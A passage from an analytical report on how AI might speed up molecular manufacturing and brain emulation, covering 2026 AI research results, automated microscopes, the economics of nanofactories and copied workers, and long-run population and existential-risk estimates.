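For the programme to finish in under a year, the physical work would have to become about four times faster if thinking made up 90 percent of the programme, and about 15 times faster if it made up 60 percent. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore requires either a very high share of thinking or a very large improvement in laboratories.

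Nobody has measured these shares for molecular manufacturing or brain emulation, and AI could change them. Better theory can make some experiments unnecessary, better planning can get more information from each one, and laboratories can run many at the same time if none needs the result of another. All of these would raise *b*. Both fields have also had little money, so part of any 30-year estimate is time spent waiting for funding. If AI made investors take the goals seriously, that delay could disappear even if experiments went no faster.

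The factor of 100 for thinking is also an assumption, and measured speed-ups are smaller. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Participants worked with one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and had eight hours of their own working time to make a program for training AI run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. This compares two models on one task, and doesn't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI. A factor of 100 isn't absurd, but it would take about eight successive gains of that size, which would multiply to about 110.

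### AI results in 2026

The best evidence that AI can speed up the thinking comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids. The proof resolved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) also cites AI's proof of a long-standing conjecture about percolation, the study of how random links form large networks.

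They then tested AI on physics, which is closer to the calculations a nanotechnologist needs. Experts supplied 50 unpublished research problems, four of them on how electrons behave in molecules and materials. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 correctly, at an average cost of under $3, and 46 without web search. The team had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

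If AI can do a day's specialist calculation for $3, checking thousands of machine designs like those in *Nanosystems* is no longer a serious obstacle. But mathematicians can check a proof without building anything, and each physics problem had a definite answer that known methods could reach. These results show that one kind of thinking has become very fast and cheap. They provide no evidence about how many experiments a new technology needs.

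Research also involves deciding what to calculate. Chandra and colleagues reported, from their own experience rather than measurements, that AI agents were poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first proved too hard, and that agents asked for new problems tended to dwell on dull details. They also wrote in October that AI had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. A month later, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's latest model had solved two open problems in the field.

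Another physics test had more mixed results. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the conditions behind published results and asked five models to work out the consequences. Without outside help, the models solved between 19 and 74 percent of the problems. Four of them solved more with tools, but they still made conceptual errors and left out parts of the argument.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often favour tasks that are easy to grade, so they can overstate what a model would do in a real job. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. In research, the models tended to reuse existing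 ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

This weakness matters a great deal for a programme limited by experiments, because a bad choice of experiment can waste months. But it may not last long, since the leading models averaged 65 percent in the October round and the best one in November averaged 82 percent. An AI that chose experiments better than people do would speed up the physical work as well as the thinking.

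### Microscopes and laboratories run by AI

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States have used AI to assemble molecules on a surface. Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, arranged carbon monoxide molecules on copper with an STM at 9.7 kelvin. The system repeats a short loop:

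1. Image-recognition software finds the molecules in a scan.
2. Another program matches each molecule with a target position and plans a path, preferably along the rows of copper atoms.
3. A program trained by reinforcement learning chooses the voltage, the current and the speed of the tip.
4. The tip drags the molecule towards its target, and the microscope scans the surface again.

The largest structure contained 37 molecules, arranged so that electrons on the copper surface behaved as they do in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. According to the laboratory's release, carried by AZoNano, building it took about 900 moves over 25 hours, at about a minute per move. That is roughly 24 moves and 40 minutes per molecule. At that rate, the system would place about 13,000 molecules in a year of continuous work.

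The release calls the process semi-automated because a person must sometimes repair the tip, although it opens by saying that the AI worked for more than 25 hours "without a human operator". The paper supports the semi-automated description. An operator stepped in while the 37-molecule structure was being built, when the tip changed and molecules began to move the wrong way. The team also arranged part of the pattern by hand first to calibrate the microscope, and retrained the program after fitting a new tip.

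The experiment also shows how physical work can limit AI. Each training example required a real move and a new scan, so Narasimha and colleagues had only a small data set, which they enlarged with artificial variations.

The task was much easier than CBN's mechanosynthesis. The tip slid whole molecules across a surface but did not join them into a larger one. In an earlier test structure, the team accepted errors of up to 0.3 nanometres, six times the distance CBN's researchers lower their tool at each attempt. The system saves an operator many hours of tedious work, but it is still very slow, at a minute per move.

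AI can also run a longer laboratory procedure. Graphene-Info's *New embodied AI system realizes first AI-created graphene and graphene FET* describes Qumus, which makes graphene and very thin electronic devices in a small robotic laboratory without human help. Many such laboratories could work day and night, which would raise *b* in the calculation above. They wouldn't shorten steps limited by how fast a chemical reaction runs or a cell grows.

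### Which steps are design and which are measurement

| | Mostly design and computing | Mostly physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular manufacturing | Choosing reactions and tool molecules, designing parts, planning the factory | Making the tools, measuring error rates, testing friction and contamination, building each generation of machines |
| Brain emulation | Tracing neurons, fitting models, planning experiments | Recording living brains, preparing and imaging tissue, measuring how synapses change, testing emulations against animals |

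Design probably makes up a larger share of the work in molecular manufacturing than in brain emulation, because engineers can choose what to build. If a part is hard to simulate or a reaction is unreliable, they can look for another. Someone emulating a brain has to copy whatever evolution and a lifetime of experience produced, including the parts that are hard to measure.

Testing would still take a long time at first. To show with 95 percent confidence that a reaction fails less than once in a million attempts, a laboratory would need about three million attempts without a failure. At one attempt a minute, a single microscope would take almost six years, and a hundred microscopes would take about three weeks. Confirming Drexler's error rate of one in a trillion would require three trillion attempts, which would take the same hundred microscopes about 57,000 years. A device that made a million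 attempts a second could finish in 35 days.

Progress could therefore speed up sharply once the first fast machines existed, since each generation would help test and build the next. Before then, AI might contribute most by finding a way to build those first machines that tolerates the error rates of present tools.

Software such as PATHFINDER is already automating the tracing of neurons in brain tissue, and more advanced AI might automate the rest. The remaining work would be mostly physical, so AI could do less to shorten it.

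### Whether emulation could arrive in time for the AI transition

Some people have hoped that emulations would make the arrival of advanced AI safer. Developers could start from a human mind instead of an unfamiliar artificial one, or copy trusted people to supervise AI systems. Either plan would work only if emulation arrived before AI greatly exceeded human abilities, or very soon afterwards.

It will probably not arrive first. Even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, and that is for a generic brain. The remaining possibility is that advanced AI would develop emulation quickly enough to be useful. Suppose an AI could do all the analysis and design instantly. The physical steps might then take:

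- **Three to six months to learn how neurons change.** Neurons grown from stem cells need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, and researchers would need at least two batches, one to find the rules and another to check them.
- **Two to four months for a mouse.** Researchers would have to scan at least one mouse brain, emulate it and compare its behaviour with the animal's, because a mistake found only after scanning a person would be impossible to correct.
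- **Two to four months for a human brain.** This covers preparing, imaging and reconstructing the tissue.

The total is 7 to 14 months if everything works the first time, not counting the time needed to build the equipment. With tissue expansion and faster light microscopes than any yet used for this purpose, imaging a human brain might take about 16,000 microscope-years, so finishing in three months would require 64,000 microscopes. The schedule also leaves little time to check whether an emulation stays sane and keeps its character for months, which would matter a great deal if the emulation were to supervise AI. The schedule is better read as a rough minimum than as a forecast. It is compatible with Amodei's view that uploading would take more than a decade, and with the 1.5 percent chance that Metaculus forecasters gave to uploading within five years of human-level AI.

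Emulations would also be expensive to run. One whose synapses could learn might need about 20,000 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would cost $40,000 an hour at $2 an hour per processor. It might think no more than about five times as fast as a person. An AI able to develop emulation within a year could already do most of the same thinking far more cheaply, so an emulation would be worth the money only for work that required a particular person or a human mind.

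Schons began studying emulation mainly in the hope that it would reduce the risks from AI, but has become less certain that it will because AI is developing so fast. The hope is more realistic if governments agree to halt the development of more advanced AI and keep to the agreement long enough for emulations to be built and tested. A few months would be too short, even on the most favourable schedule.

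## Economic models of cheap fabrication and copied workers

Molecular manufacturing would help everyone who buys goods by making them cheaper. Copied workers would make labour cheaper, but that would also lower the income of anyone who works for a living. Economic models of the two technologies therefore reach very different conclusions about abundance.

### What a nanofactory would make cheaper

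The price of a product has to cover materials, energy, machinery, labour, land, design and permission, which here means licences, taxes, insurance and the cost of meeting regulations. Drexler and Pamlin estimate how advanced molecular manufacturing would change the cost of the first five. The table applies their ratios, most of which are upper limits, to a hypothetical product that costs $100 today, and assumes that the costs of design and permission stay the same.

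| Part of the price | Today | Share that remains | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | $30 | 1/10 | $3.00 |
| Energy | $5 | All | $5.00 |
| Machinery | $10 | 1/100 | $0.10 |
| Labour | $30 | 1/100 | $0.30 |
| Land for the factory | $5 | 1/100 | $0.05 |
| Design | $12 | All | $12.00 |
| Permission | $8 | All | $8.00 |
| Total | $100 | | $28.45 |

Materials become cheap because the factory uses common substances such as water, nitrogen and carbon dioxide, and because stronger products need less material. Energy costs stay about the same because building with molecules takes somewhat more energy per kilogram, but the products weigh less.

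Design and permission make up 70 percent of the new price. Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* notes that a company pays for design once for each kind of product, not for each copy. A design that costs $12 million adds $12 to the price if the company sells a million copies, but only 12 cents if it sells 100 million. Popular goods could therefore become much cheaper than the table shows, while one-off goods would do so only if design also became cheap, perhaps through AI. Chris Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) adds that precise parts would cost no more to make than crude ones. A product could hold more than a billion times as many parts as a conventional one of the same size, far too many for anyone to design one by one.

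Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, estimates the price per kilogram of goods made by a household nanofactory. He assumes a machine that weighs 10 kilograms, costs $4,400 and makes a kilogram of goods an hour. If it runs half the time for ten years, it makes about 44,000 kilograms, so its purchase price adds $0.10 to the price of each kilogram. Freitas allows another $0.20 per kilogram for taxes, regulation, design rights and finance. The rest of the price depends on the feedstock. He considers a cheap hydrocarbon gas and acetylene, which suits the chemistry better and contains about 67 megajoules (18.6 kilowatt-hours) of bond energy per kilogram, or about $1.85 at the electricity price of the time.

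| Cost per kilogram | Cheap gas | Acetylene, electricity at $0.10 per kWh | Acetylene, electricity at $0.01 per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedstock and its energy | $0.70 | $1.85 | $0.19 |
| Nanofactory | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Taxes, rights and finance | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Total | $1.00 | $2.15 | $0.49 |

For comparison, Freitas put bread and meat at $3 to $5 a kilogram, good shoes at about $100 and a laptop at about $1,000. He expected the prices of durable goods to fall about 100-fold over two decades, but those of food and other nondurables only about fivefold. The plants and animals that farmers use are already self-copying machinery, so food prices have less room to fall. The larger drop has a precedent in aluminium, whose price fell from $16 a pound in 1884 to $0.19 in 1914, after chemists found a way to extract it with electricity.

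The energy figure is the least certain. Freitas and Merkle calculated that one early assembler design would use 3.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> joules per kilogram, about a million times the heat that Drexler's example factory gives off per kilogram. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the energy alone would cost about $100,000 a kilogram. They expected later designs to use much less energy, but the forecast of cheap goods depends on that improvement.

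A nanofactory also can't turn one element into another. Freitas quotes $110 a kilogram for silicon supplied as a gas and $1,150 for germanium, so products made mostly of carbon would benefit most. A nanofactory wouldn't create land for houses either. Freitas expects builders' costs to fall about tenfold, but thinks buyers may spend the savings on bigger houses and on outbidding one another for good sites.

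Restrictions on self-copying could matter more than any of the physical costs. Freitas estimates that a nanofactory might cost only $10 to make, and that the rest of its $4,400 price would go to marketing, legal costs, insurance and profit. He expects manufacturers and governments to prevent nanofactories from making more nanofactories, because nobody could profit for long from a product that copies itself and because governments would fear misuse. If he is right, households would not get the full benefit of self-copying.

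### Growth by self-copying

Self-copying machines make capital cheap because each machine costs only the inputs needed to build it. Starting from a single device of 10<sup>−15</sup> kilograms, the machines would need about 50 doublings to reach a total mass of one kilogram, since 2<sup>50</sup> is about 10<sup>15</sup>. Rintamaki lists a doubling time of under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours) among the main claims of *Nanosystems*. At that rate, 50 doublings would take less than six days.

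Growth by repeated doubling uses half its material and energy in the last doubling, so a shortage can appear suddenly. If factories gave off as much heat per kilogram as Drexler's example, 16 million tonnes of them would release about 18 trillion watts, roughly the rate at which the world now uses energy. Starting from one kilogram, they would reach that mass in only 34 doublings.

After that, the factories would have to build their own power supply, which limits how fast they can grow. Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) measures this limit by energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to deliver the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to build and delivers 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that ran on such panels could grow by at most a tenth each day, so it would take at least about a week to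 double.

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Binder sketches a much lighter system of thin plastic panels, iron batteries and power lines that would last only a year but generate that much energy in about ten days. Once the factories that make it and the delays between steps are included, the system could double in ten days to a month. This limit would also apply to nanotechnology if it had to store power overnight and send it long distances, because chemical bonds limit how much energy any battery can hold. Binder can't rule out nanotechnology doubling in several days if it did all its work where it collected the sunlight. The machines could keep doubling every hour only while they drew on energy supplied by something else.

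Heat, the supply of elements and the amount of land also limit self-copying. Freitas estimates that the planet could absorb the extra heat from about 10 kilograms of active nanomachinery per person without ecological damage. Passive objects such as diamond furniture would not count towards this limit. Binder's panels would use up the known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 trillion watts, although other designs could avoid caesium, and seawater contains more iodine. Covering all the world's land with panels would yield about 6,000 trillion watts, fewer than nine doublings above present use. Self-copying could make a society very rich very quickly, but these limits would soon slow it down on Earth.

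### Whether abundance needs molecular manufacturing

Ordinary robots can also build factories that make more robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe this process in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which divides it into three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the human workers. With present physical technology, the robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year.
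3. Nanotechnology takes over, with very small machines that could double in days or weeks.

Nanotechnology therefore enters only after AI and robots have already increased output enormously.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, tests the second stage against US government data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it uses. Suppose, for example, that $100 of machinery, operated by robots, makes $60 of new machinery a year after replacing whatever wears out. If the owners reinvest all of it as it is made, the stock doubles in about 14 months. Today's owners would gain little from this because they would have no workers for the extra factories. Binder calculates growth in the same way for all the industries together, assuming no new production methods.

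| Economy | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Robots, all output reinvested | About a year |
| Robots, half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Robots, all output reinvested, no fossil fuels | Closer to two years |
| Solar power designed for rapid copying | Ten days to a month |
| Nanotechnology, in Davidson and Hadshar's third stage | Days or weeks |

The solar figure is a limit set by the energy supply, not a forecast for a whole economy. Making robots and computer chips might take longer.

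The robot economy would also start slowly. Investors would compete for machine tools and construction workers, so Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, and total production to take several years to double. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output was doubling every six months. The supply of high-precision gears for the robots' joints would currently limit production to about 500,000 a year. At the recent rate of growth, manufacturers would reach that limit in about two and a half years.

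Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. With a doubling time of 20 months, a tenfold increase takes about five and a half years. Allowing for the slow start, Binder thinks the world could reach this standard within about a decade of full automation. The wait would be fairly short even without nanotechnology, which could shorten it by some years.

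The main uncertainty is whether AI and robots can do nearly all industrial work. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that economists who predict only slightly faster growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. Even if one task in 20 still needed people, output could grow about 20-fold before labour ran short, because workers freed from the other 19 could move to it. This assumes that people can retrain and that most of them can do the remaining task.

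Binder's forecast relies on industrial processes that already work. Robots are therefore a firmer basis for forecasting plentiful food, housing and ordinary goods than a nanofactory, which relies on machines that nobody has built. Molecular manufacturing is necessary only for forecasts that include things robots couldn't make with existing methods, such as large structures of flawless diamond.

### Hanson's model of copied workers

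The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), describes a society in which brain emulations, or "ems", do most of the work. His argument about wages applies supply and demand to workers whom anyone with a computer can copy:

1. A company emulates one productive person and trains the emulation for a job.
2. The company can now create another trained worker for little more than the cost of the computer that runs it.
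3. As long as the wage is higher than this cost, somebody can profit by making another copy.
4. The copies compete for jobs, so the wage falls.
5. Copying stops being profitable when the wage only just covers the cost of a copy.

In an interview for Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans*, Hanson gives three parts of the final wage. They can be written as:

wage = *h* + *T*/*n* + *p*

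Here *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware, *T* is the cost of training, *n* is the number of trained copies that share it, and *p* is a small payment that gets at least two good emulations to compete for the job. Suppose hardware costs $1 an hour. Training costs $1 million, shared by 1,000 copies that each work 10,000 hours, which adds $0.10 an hour. If *p* is $0.05, the wage is $1.15 an hour, even for a brilliant surgeon or engineer. Skills earn more today when few people have them, but companies could copy a skilled emulation as easily as any other.

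Total output can still rise greatly when wages fall. A million people who earn $50 an hour receive $50 million an hour in total. Ten billion emulations earning $1.15 an hour would receive $11.5 billion, or 230 times as much, although each would earn less than a fortieth of the human wage. Their output would be worth more than their wages, and the difference would go to the owners of land, computers and other capital.

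Subsistence for an emulation means being able to pay for the hardware, energy and cooling that keep it running. It needn't feel hungry or cold, because a pleasant virtual room costs little. But Hanson expects emulations to spend most of their time working, and most to be temporary copies deleted after a short task.

The model applies only once emulations are cheap. The emulation described in the previous section would cost $40,000 an hour and think at most five times as fast as a person, so an hour's worth of human thinking would cost at least $8,000. The cost of hardware would have to fall by a factor of about 160 before this emulation could compete with a person paid $50 an hour, and further before wages fell to a dollar.

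### How this conflicts with post-scarcity

In Hanson's economy, almost every good could be cheap, but most minds would still have to earn enough to pay for the computer time they need to exist.

Biological humans could be much better off. In a post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan recounts nearly agreeing with Hanson that humans might consume far more than subsistence while intelligent machines, which would vastly outnumber them, earned only enough to keep running. Suppose ten billion people each had an income of $1 million a year, and ten trillion emulations each had $1,000. The average income would be about $2,000. This world would be post-scarcity for the people but not for the emulations, which would be nearly all of the minds in it. The difference matters particularly in forecasts where everyone uploads, because the people the forecast is meant to make rich would then be competing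 with copies.

**Free copying** is the assumption that lowers wages most. In a passage reproduced on Econlib, Hanson assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that they haven't organised to avoid competing. Even if nearly all emulations refused, copies of one willing worker could fill millions of jobs in the same occupation. A limit on copying would therefore need to cover almost everyone, including people in other countries.

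Emulations with low wages could live on rent if each owned enough land or computing hardware. But if an emulation with $1 million made 1,000 copies and shared its wealth equally with them, each would have about $1,000. Shared ownership would protect emulations only if their wealth grew at least as fast as their numbers. Humans cannot copy themselves, so a modest stake in a fast-growing economy could keep them rich.

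Regulation could set a minimum wage or require anyone who makes a copy to provide for it. Companies would then create fewer emulations, but each would live better. However, a country with looser rules could attract these companies and grow faster, which is the same problem Binder describes for robots. Regulation would probably have to be international, or backed by a country strong enough to withstand the competition.

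**Competition from other AI** could make Hanson's world unlikely. If an AI did the same work for a tenth of the cost of running an emulation, employers wouldn't hire emulations even at subsistence wages. Any emulations would then have to live on gifts, property or public support. In a related objection, Caplan (Econlib, 2016) argued that Hanson predicts how emulations would behave from how people behave, although employers would choose whom to copy. Caplan thinks they would choose the most "robot-like" humans, workaholics with little personal life. A society of such copies might be more like a society of artificial workers than like present human society.

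Avoiding emulations would not protect human wages, because employers could copy AI workers too. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that investment can increase the number of AI workers but not the supply of basic resources such as land. As these resources became the limit on production, an extra human worker would add very little output. New technology might keep wages up for a time by making human work more productive, but the article describes an eventual fall below subsistence as "highly plausible". Most people would then depend on property or public payments instead of wages for their share of the abundance.

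### What stays scarce

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch distinguished material goods, which an economy can produce more of, from positional goods. The value of a positional good depends on other people not having it or not using it at the same time. Hirsch compared the pursuit of such goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

Rank is the clearest example of something that would stay scarce, because only a tenth of people can be in the richest tenth, however rich everybody becomes. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* treats the wish to outdo others as one reason people might keep striving after machines had met their material needs. Two rivals could still each want a larger yacht than the other's, which they can't both have.

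Particular places also stay scarce. If 1,000 families want the 100 houses on a bay and every family becomes ten times richer, they can all bid ten times as much, and the same 100 families get the houses. Virtual reality could give every family a perfect copy of the bay, which might satisfy those who want the view but not those who want to live where their grandparents did.

A nanofactory might copy a famous painting so exactly that no expert could tell the two apart, but the artist would have touched only the original. Some collectors might stop caring about the difference, while others might pay more for the original because a perfect copy would no longer be special.

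People can't all receive a lot of attention from one another either. If everyone wanted an audience of 1,000 people for an hour a day, each person would have to spend 1,000 hours a day watching. AI could provide endless attentive listeners, but someone who wants to be admired by other humans may not accept them. Copying people wouldn't remove the shortage, because each copy could give attention but would also want it.

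Positional goods don't rule out post-scarcity, since most other goods could still be so cheap that price wouldn't limit how much people used. But money and inequality would still matter, perhaps more visibly, because people would have little else to compete for. If human nature becomes malleable at technological maturity, as Bostrom suggests, people could change themselves so that they no longer wanted to outrank anyone, though someone who enjoys winning might not choose to.

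## What long-run forecasts owe to each premise

Robots could bring ordinary abundance without nanofactories or uploads. Some longer-range forecasts rely more on one or both technologies, particularly estimates of how many people could ever live.

### Estimates of future population

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many possible lives go unlived for every century that humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, a huge group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He makes two estimates, both of which assume 10<sup>13</sup> stars. In the lower one, about 10<sup>10</sup> biological people live around each star, which gives 10<sup>23</sup> lives a century. In the higher one, computers built with advanced molecular nanotechnology use each star's energy to perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second. If simulating a human brain takes 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second,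 the number of lives is:

10<sup>13</sup> × 10<sup>42</sup> / 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup> a century

Minds on computers therefore add 15 orders of magnitude. The paper's figures for each second of delay, 10<sup>29</sup> and 10<sup>13</sup> lives, differ by 16 only because they are rounded. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the unrounded figures are 3.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> and 3.2 × 10<sup>13</sup>.

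The two estimates also differ in how much starlight is used. In the lower one, each star supports about as many people as the Earth might hold, while in the higher one, minds use a star's whole output. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so roughly nine of the 15 orders of magnitude come from collecting more light. Biological people in space habitats could also do that. The other six come from minds that need very little power. If 10<sup>25</sup> minds shared the Sun's output, each would have about 38 watts, while ten billion people on Earth have about 19 million watts of sunlight each.

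These last six orders of magnitude depend on extremely efficient computers. The emulation described earlier might need 20,000 processors. At 700 watts each, they would use 14 million watts, so a star could support hardly more emulations than biological people. To reach Bostrom's figure, the hardware would have to become about 370,000 times more efficient. Molecular manufacturing is one possible way to achieve this, though ordinary chips could also become much more efficient.

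*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) makes similar estimates for four regions. The largest, the "affectable universe", is everything that people could still influence despite the expansion of space.

| Region | Biological lives per century | Digital lives per century |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Solar System | 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> |
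| Milky Way | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>34</sup> |
| Affectable universe | 10<sup>35</sup> | 10<sup>44</sup> |

The digital figures assume that each digital mind uses about as much power as a human brain, roughly 20 watts, and that only 1 percent of the available light goes to these minds. The biological figure for the Milky Way, 10<sup>25</sup>, appears to be a mistake. Newberry multiplies the Solar System's 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> people by at least 100 billion stars, which gives 2 × 10<sup>30</sup>. The figure for the affectable universe should rise by the same factor, to about 10<sup>40</sup>. After this correction, digital minds add about four orders of magnitude in every region.

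Newberry also cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which puts the number of future lives at 10<sup>35</sup> if they are biological and 10<sup>58</sup> if they are digital. This difference of 23 orders of magnitude is again between sparsely settled planets and computers that use nearly all of a star's light.

All the digital estimates require minds that are conscious and have lives worth living, but those minds needn't be copies of human brains. Newberry supports the prospect of digital people with surveys about progress in AI, not with progress in brain emulation.

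### Space settlement by self-copying probes

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe how a civilisation could start settling every galaxy within its reach:

1. Automated machines build a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and begin mining.
2. They launch the material into space and turn it into solar collectors, which send power back to Mercury and speed up the mining. If each batch takes five years to process, the machines take the whole planet apart in about 31 years.
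3. The collectors power electromagnetic launchers, which fire probes at other galaxies.
4. Each probe slows down with its own rocket, lands on a planet or asteroid, and builds more probes.

In the version with fusion rockets, the launchers send two 15-tonne probes to each of about 760 million galaxies at 80 percent of the speed of light. The launches use the collectors' entire output for six hours.

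The six-hour figure depends on the self-copying part of each probe weighing only 30 grams, including its AI. Armstrong and Sandberg find this reasonable because an acorn weighing about a gram can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. They also consider a 500-tonne device based on a conventional design from 1980. Launching probes that carry it would take between 754 and 11,400 years of the collectors' output, depending on the rocket. That is still short compared with the billions of years that galaxies last. The plan therefore needs machines that can copy themselves, but not ones that build atom by atom.

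A 30-gram probe cannot carry human passengers, so people would have to travel as data or be created after it arrived. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a gram of specially made diamond could store about 60 million human brains at 100 terabytes each. If each emulation needs 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, as estimated earlier, the same gram would store between two and five million.

None of this determines when settlement would begin. Armstrong and Sandberg expect self-copying machines and AI to become available over the next few millennia. *All possible views about humanity's future are wild* argues that the technology for rapid expansion through the galaxy could arrive this century, which would require much faster progress.

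### Which forecasts need which premise

| Forecast | Molecular manufacturing | Working emulations | Conscious emulations | Survival of the same person | Another route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material abundance | Only for goods that robots couldn't make | No | No | No | Ordinary robots run by AI |
| Radical life extension | No | Only for uploading | Only for uploading | Only for uploading | Biotechnology |
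| Very large future populations | Perhaps, for very efficient computers | No | No, if conscious AI exists | No | Conscious AI, or people in space habitats |
| Fast space settlement | No, but tiny probes would be cheaper to launch | Only if people travel as data | Only if people travel as data | Only if travellers want to arrive themselves | Probes and factories run by AI |
| Fast military or political change | No | No | No | No | AI, ordinary robots or biological weapons |

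In every row, something other than molecular manufacturing or uploading could produce at least a weaker version of the forecast outcome. Most of the alternatives rely on advanced AI, so a forecast that could come true without either technology may still fail if AI progress stalls.

A forecast can also come to rely on a different technology over time. *Astronomical Waste* suggests that nanotechnology might let doctors halt and reverse ageing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to develop rejuvenation treatments and adds that the argument doesn't require mind uploading.

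Some versions of these forecasts require uploading. Medicine could stop people ageing, but it couldn't give them a backup copy in case an accident destroyed their body.

### An example with probabilities

Suppose someone wants to estimate the chance that a person alive today will escape death by uploading. The numbers here are only illustrations:

- There is a 30 percent chance that researchers learn to make a working emulation of a particular person in time.
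- If they do, there is a 70 percent chance that the emulation is conscious.
- If it is conscious, there is a 50 percent chance that it is the same person.
- If it is the same person, there is a 60 percent chance that the person can get the procedure and that others keep the emulation running.

The chance that all four conditions hold is:

0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.063, or about 6 percent

Now suppose there is also a 30 percent chance that medicine will stop this person from ageing. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

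1 − (1 − 0.063) × (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.344, or about 34 percent

The total would fall only to 30 percent without uploading, but to 6 percent without medicine. Someone who mainly hopes for a longer life therefore has less at stake in debates about uploading than the length of those debates might suggest.

The four conditions affect one another. For example, if an emulation worked without copying the fine chemistry inside neurons, that would weaken one reason for doubting that it was conscious. Each number in the calculation is therefore the chance that a condition holds if the earlier ones do. Estimating the four chances separately and then multiplying them would be a mistake.

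Medicine and brain emulation aren't really independent routes either. Advanced AI could speed up both, and a war or an AI disaster could stop both, so the second route adds less protection than an independent one would.

Large digital populations give a clearer example. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that computers can be conscious at all. If they can, there is a 40 percent chance that emulations will create a large population and a separate 70 percent chance that AI minds will. The chance that at least one route succeeds is:

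0.6 × [1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.7)] ≈ 0.49

Treating the two routes as independent, with chances of 24 and 42 percent, would give a total of 56 percent. Every kind of digital mind needs computers to be capable of consciousness, so adding more kinds could never raise the true figure above 60 percent.

### Small chances of enormous value

Under expected value reasoning, someone who thinks digital minds are very unlikely should still give them great weight if the possible outcome is good enough. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one in a trillion chance of creating 10<sup>38</sup> lives therefore has an expected value of 10<sup>26</sup> lives, a thousand times Bostrom's biological estimate for a whole century.

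In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom uses expected value to argue for safety rather than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny part of what the future could hold, while extinction loses all of it. Existential risk is the risk of an event that ends intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently ruins its prospects. Bostrom calculates that lowering this risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

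The argument for reducing extinction risk doesn't need digital minds or nanotechnology. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes a 2013 calculation in which Bostrom assumes that humanity stays on Earth and about 10<sup>16</sup> more people live there. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save an expected 100 million lives.

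Thorstad objects to the size of these numbers. Even a one in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years requires extinction risk to stay below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put that risk at 15 to 20 percent this century. A seemingly tiny reduction in risk may therefore require enormous safety improvements over millions of years, and people today can't control most of those improvements.

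High risk in later centuries also makes the expected future much shorter. If the risk in each century is *r*, humanity can expect to survive for this many more centuries:

(1 − *r*) / *r*

Saving humanity from one danger is worth less if another will probably destroy it soon afterwards. If the risk of extinction is 20 percent per century, humanity can expect to survive only four more centuries. At that risk, Thorstad reduces an estimate of 10<sup>36</sup> biological lives in the Milky Way to about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. At a risk of 1 percent, the result is about 10<sup>27</sup>.

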